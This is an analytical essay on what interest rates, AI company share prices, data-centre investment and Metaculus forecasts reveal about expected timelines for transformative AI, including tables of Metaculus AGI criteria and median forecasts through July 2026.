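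Andrews and Farboodi conclude that investors take the possibility of transformative AI seriously, but their specific expectations are less clear. In a simple version of the standard model, each release lowered either expected consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points a year or the annual chance of an extreme outcome (extinction or unlimited abundance) by 0.098 points. Over 30 releases, the second figure adds up to 2.9 points, so investors would have had to start out believing the annual chance was at least 2.9%, which doesn't fit the low interest rates of 2022. Andrews and Farboodi also find these effects surprisingly large and consider other explanations.

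One explanation is that AI shifts wealth from workers to shareholders. Workers who expect lower wages save more and buy safe bonds, which lowers yields even if the economy is about to boom. In Caleb Maresca's model of this effect, AGI raises growth from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero (abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates*, 2026).

Another explanation, from Kung, Lustig and Paron's *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, is that faster growth makes government debt safer by raising tax revenue much more than spending. In their calculation for 17 releases, the 10-year yield fell by 0.09 percentage points over fifteen days. Andrews and Farboodi found little change in the price of insurance against an American default, which counts against this explanation. Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, found that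 yields fell around releases of closed models but rose around releases of models that anyone could download. Investors may therefore care about who will profit from AI as well as how fast it improves.

These studies make it less likely that bond investors ignore AI altogether. But if faster AI progress can lower yields, low yields are no longer clear evidence of long timelines.

### From low rates to long timelines

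Investors might know about AI without having considered growth of 30% a year. Readers of *AGI and the EMH*, the LessWrong version of the 2023 post, argued about whether traders had thought about the question at all. By 2026 the subject was familiar. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) report that Federal Reserve policymakers have debated how AI affects interest rates, and *Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates?*, from the bond investor PIMCO, argues that AI may lower them. But Halperin was still discussing why interest rates didn't reflect Silicon Valley's growth expectations in Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026).

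Traders who do expect transformation may also be unable to profit from it. If rates are too low, a trader can borrow long-term bonds, sell them, and buy them back after rates have risen. If the 30-year rate rose from 1.6% to 3.6%, a 30-year bond that makes a single payment at maturity would lose 44% of its price. Chow and colleagues estimated that mispriced American government debt alone offered at least $1 trillion in such gains. But the trader profits only when other investors come to expect transformation too, which could take years. If that happens just before everyone dies or becomes immensely rich, the profit is worth very little. Traders who expect a sudden transformation therefore have much less reason to correct prices than those who expect it to become obvious gradually.

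Chow and colleagues anticipated the objection that AI's gains might go to only a few people. They replied that rich investors have more influence on asset prices, and that an economy can't grow by 30% a year without benefiting most people. Maresca's model weakens the first reply, because the people whose savings set the bond rate may not be the ones who own the AI companies. Growth may also consist of new kinds of goods instead of more of the old ones. If there is always something new worth buying, extra money stays valuable and people have less reason to stop saving. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) likewise objects that economic growth can take different forms. New goods wouldn't stop rates from rising if investors expected extinction, however.

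Ageing populations, tariffs and government borrowing also affect interest rates. Chow and colleagues argue that growth of 30% would overwhelm these influences. That is true if investors are nearly certain of such growth, but not if they give it a 10% or 20% chance.

Low rates are also evidence about growth rather than when AGI arrives. If bond investors agree with the economists in the Karger study, who expected only modestly faster growth even from rapid AI progress, rates would hardly move even with AGI three years away.

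How much weight this evidence still carries depends mostly on how far one trusts investors to foresee a transformation. Suppose a reader gives explosive growth a 40% chance of arriving within 15 years and is sure that rates would be low if it were further off. Suppose also that if it will arrive within 15 years, rates have only a 10% chance of being this low if investors can foresee it, but are certain to be this low if they can't. A reader who thinks there is an 80% chance that investors can foresee it should then lower the 40% to 16%, while one who thinks there is a 30% chance should lower it only to 33%. Maresca's model reduces both adjustments, because it allows low rates even when investors foresee AGI. Bond rates therefore count somewhat against explosive growth in the next few years, but they don't give a usable probability for 2030 or 2040.

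### Share prices and investment

The high share prices of AI companies don't necessarily show that investors expect transformative AI soon, because a company can be worth trillions without transforming the world. Erdil estimates the world's remote wages at $20 trillion. A company whose annual profit equalled 1% of that would earn $200 billion, and if investors valued it at 25 times its profit, it would be worth $5 trillion while AI still did only a small part of the world's work.

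Expecting transformative AI doesn't always raise share prices. Chow and colleagues point out that shares are worthless if AI kills everyone, that a government might seize a company that built transformative AI, and that the company that succeeds may not be listed on a stock exchange. Faster growth also raises interest rates, which lowers the present value of future profits. Neither Nvidia's share price nor the S&P 500 moved in a clear direction around the releases that Andrews and Farboodi studied.

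Investment in data centres is better evidence, because companies lose money if demand doesn't appear. Sarma and colleagues consider such spending useful for forecasting because it reflects informed bets. But a company should spend $100 billion on a 10% chance of winning a business worth $2 trillion, because the expected gain is $200 billion. It may also spend to avoid losing customers to a rival. Large investments therefore show that executives think very valuable AI is plausible, but those executives could still think that transformation is probably decades away.

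### Metaculus's AGI questions

Metaculus users forecast dates directly by submitting probability distributions, which the site combines. Its two main questions on the subject are *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) and *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020). Each requires a single system to pass a fixed set of tests.

| | Weakly general AI | General AI |
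|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Pass a fairly easy Turing test, in which judges try to tell it from a person | Pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and sound, in which judges ask difficult questions |
| Knowledge and reasoning | Work out what ambiguous pronouns refer to, and do well on the mathematics section of an American college entrance exam | Score 90% on average across exams in many subjects |
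| Other skill | Learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from under 100 hours of play | Solve programming problems from job interviews, and assemble a complicated model car from instructions |

Neither set of criteria measures AI's effect on the economy. A system could pass every test and still be too expensive or unreliable to replace many workers. Conversely, AI that automated scientific research but couldn't build a model car wouldn't count as general. In Manifold's play-money market *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, traders gave a 76% chance that the system that meets the criteria for general AI won't really be AGI. Only seven people had traded, so this is very weak evidence.

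The forecasts also vary greatly with the question. Andrews and Farboodi report that Metaculus users have put the probability of human-level AI before 2040 above 95% since autumn 2023. The October 2025 distribution for general AI implies only about 64% by the same date. Another Metaculus question is when the world economy will first grow by more than 30% in a year. This is a much closer match to transformative AI, but the question had 144 forecasters in June 2026, compared with over 1,900 for general AI.

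| Date of forecast | Median for weakly general AI | Median for general AI |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | December 2026 | – |
| February 2025 | – | April 2030 |
| July–August 2025 | May 2027 | July 2032 |
| October 2025 | – | June 2033 |
| March–April 2026 | April 2028 | September 2032 |
| July 2026 | August 2028 | October 2032 |

Between early 2025 and July 2026, Metaculus's median forecast for the arrival of general AI moved later by two and a half years, although AI was improving quickly. This doesn't mean that forecasters became more sceptical, because the passage of time alone would have moved the median further. In February 2025 the forecast gave a 25% chance of arrival by October 2026, 50% by April 2030 and 75% by April 2038. Anyone who held that view and learned only that general AI hadn't arrived by July 2026 would have moved the median to about October 2033. The actual median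 was a year earlier, so other news, or the forecasters who joined in the meantime, had moved the forecast earlier.

Metaculus users have little incentive to forecast carefully on general AI. The site isn't a betting market, and its question on general AI can stay open until December 2199. A user who enters 2060 may wait decades to learn whether the forecast was good, and until then gains little from studying the subject for a week instead of copying the current median. Users do get feedback on questions about the next year or two, but as with LEAP's experts and superforecasters, accuracy on those questions may not carry over to AGI. Having many forecasters doesn't solve this problem if most of them rely on one another.

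The October 2025 Metaculus distribution implies a probability of about 37% that general AI, as Metaculus defines it, will arrive by the end of 2030, and 66% by the end of 2040. The first figure is interpolated between 25% in October 2028 and 50% in June 2033, and the second between 50% in June 2033 and 75% in June 2045. The July 2026 median implies about 36% by the end of 2030 if the probability rises evenly from zero in July 2026.
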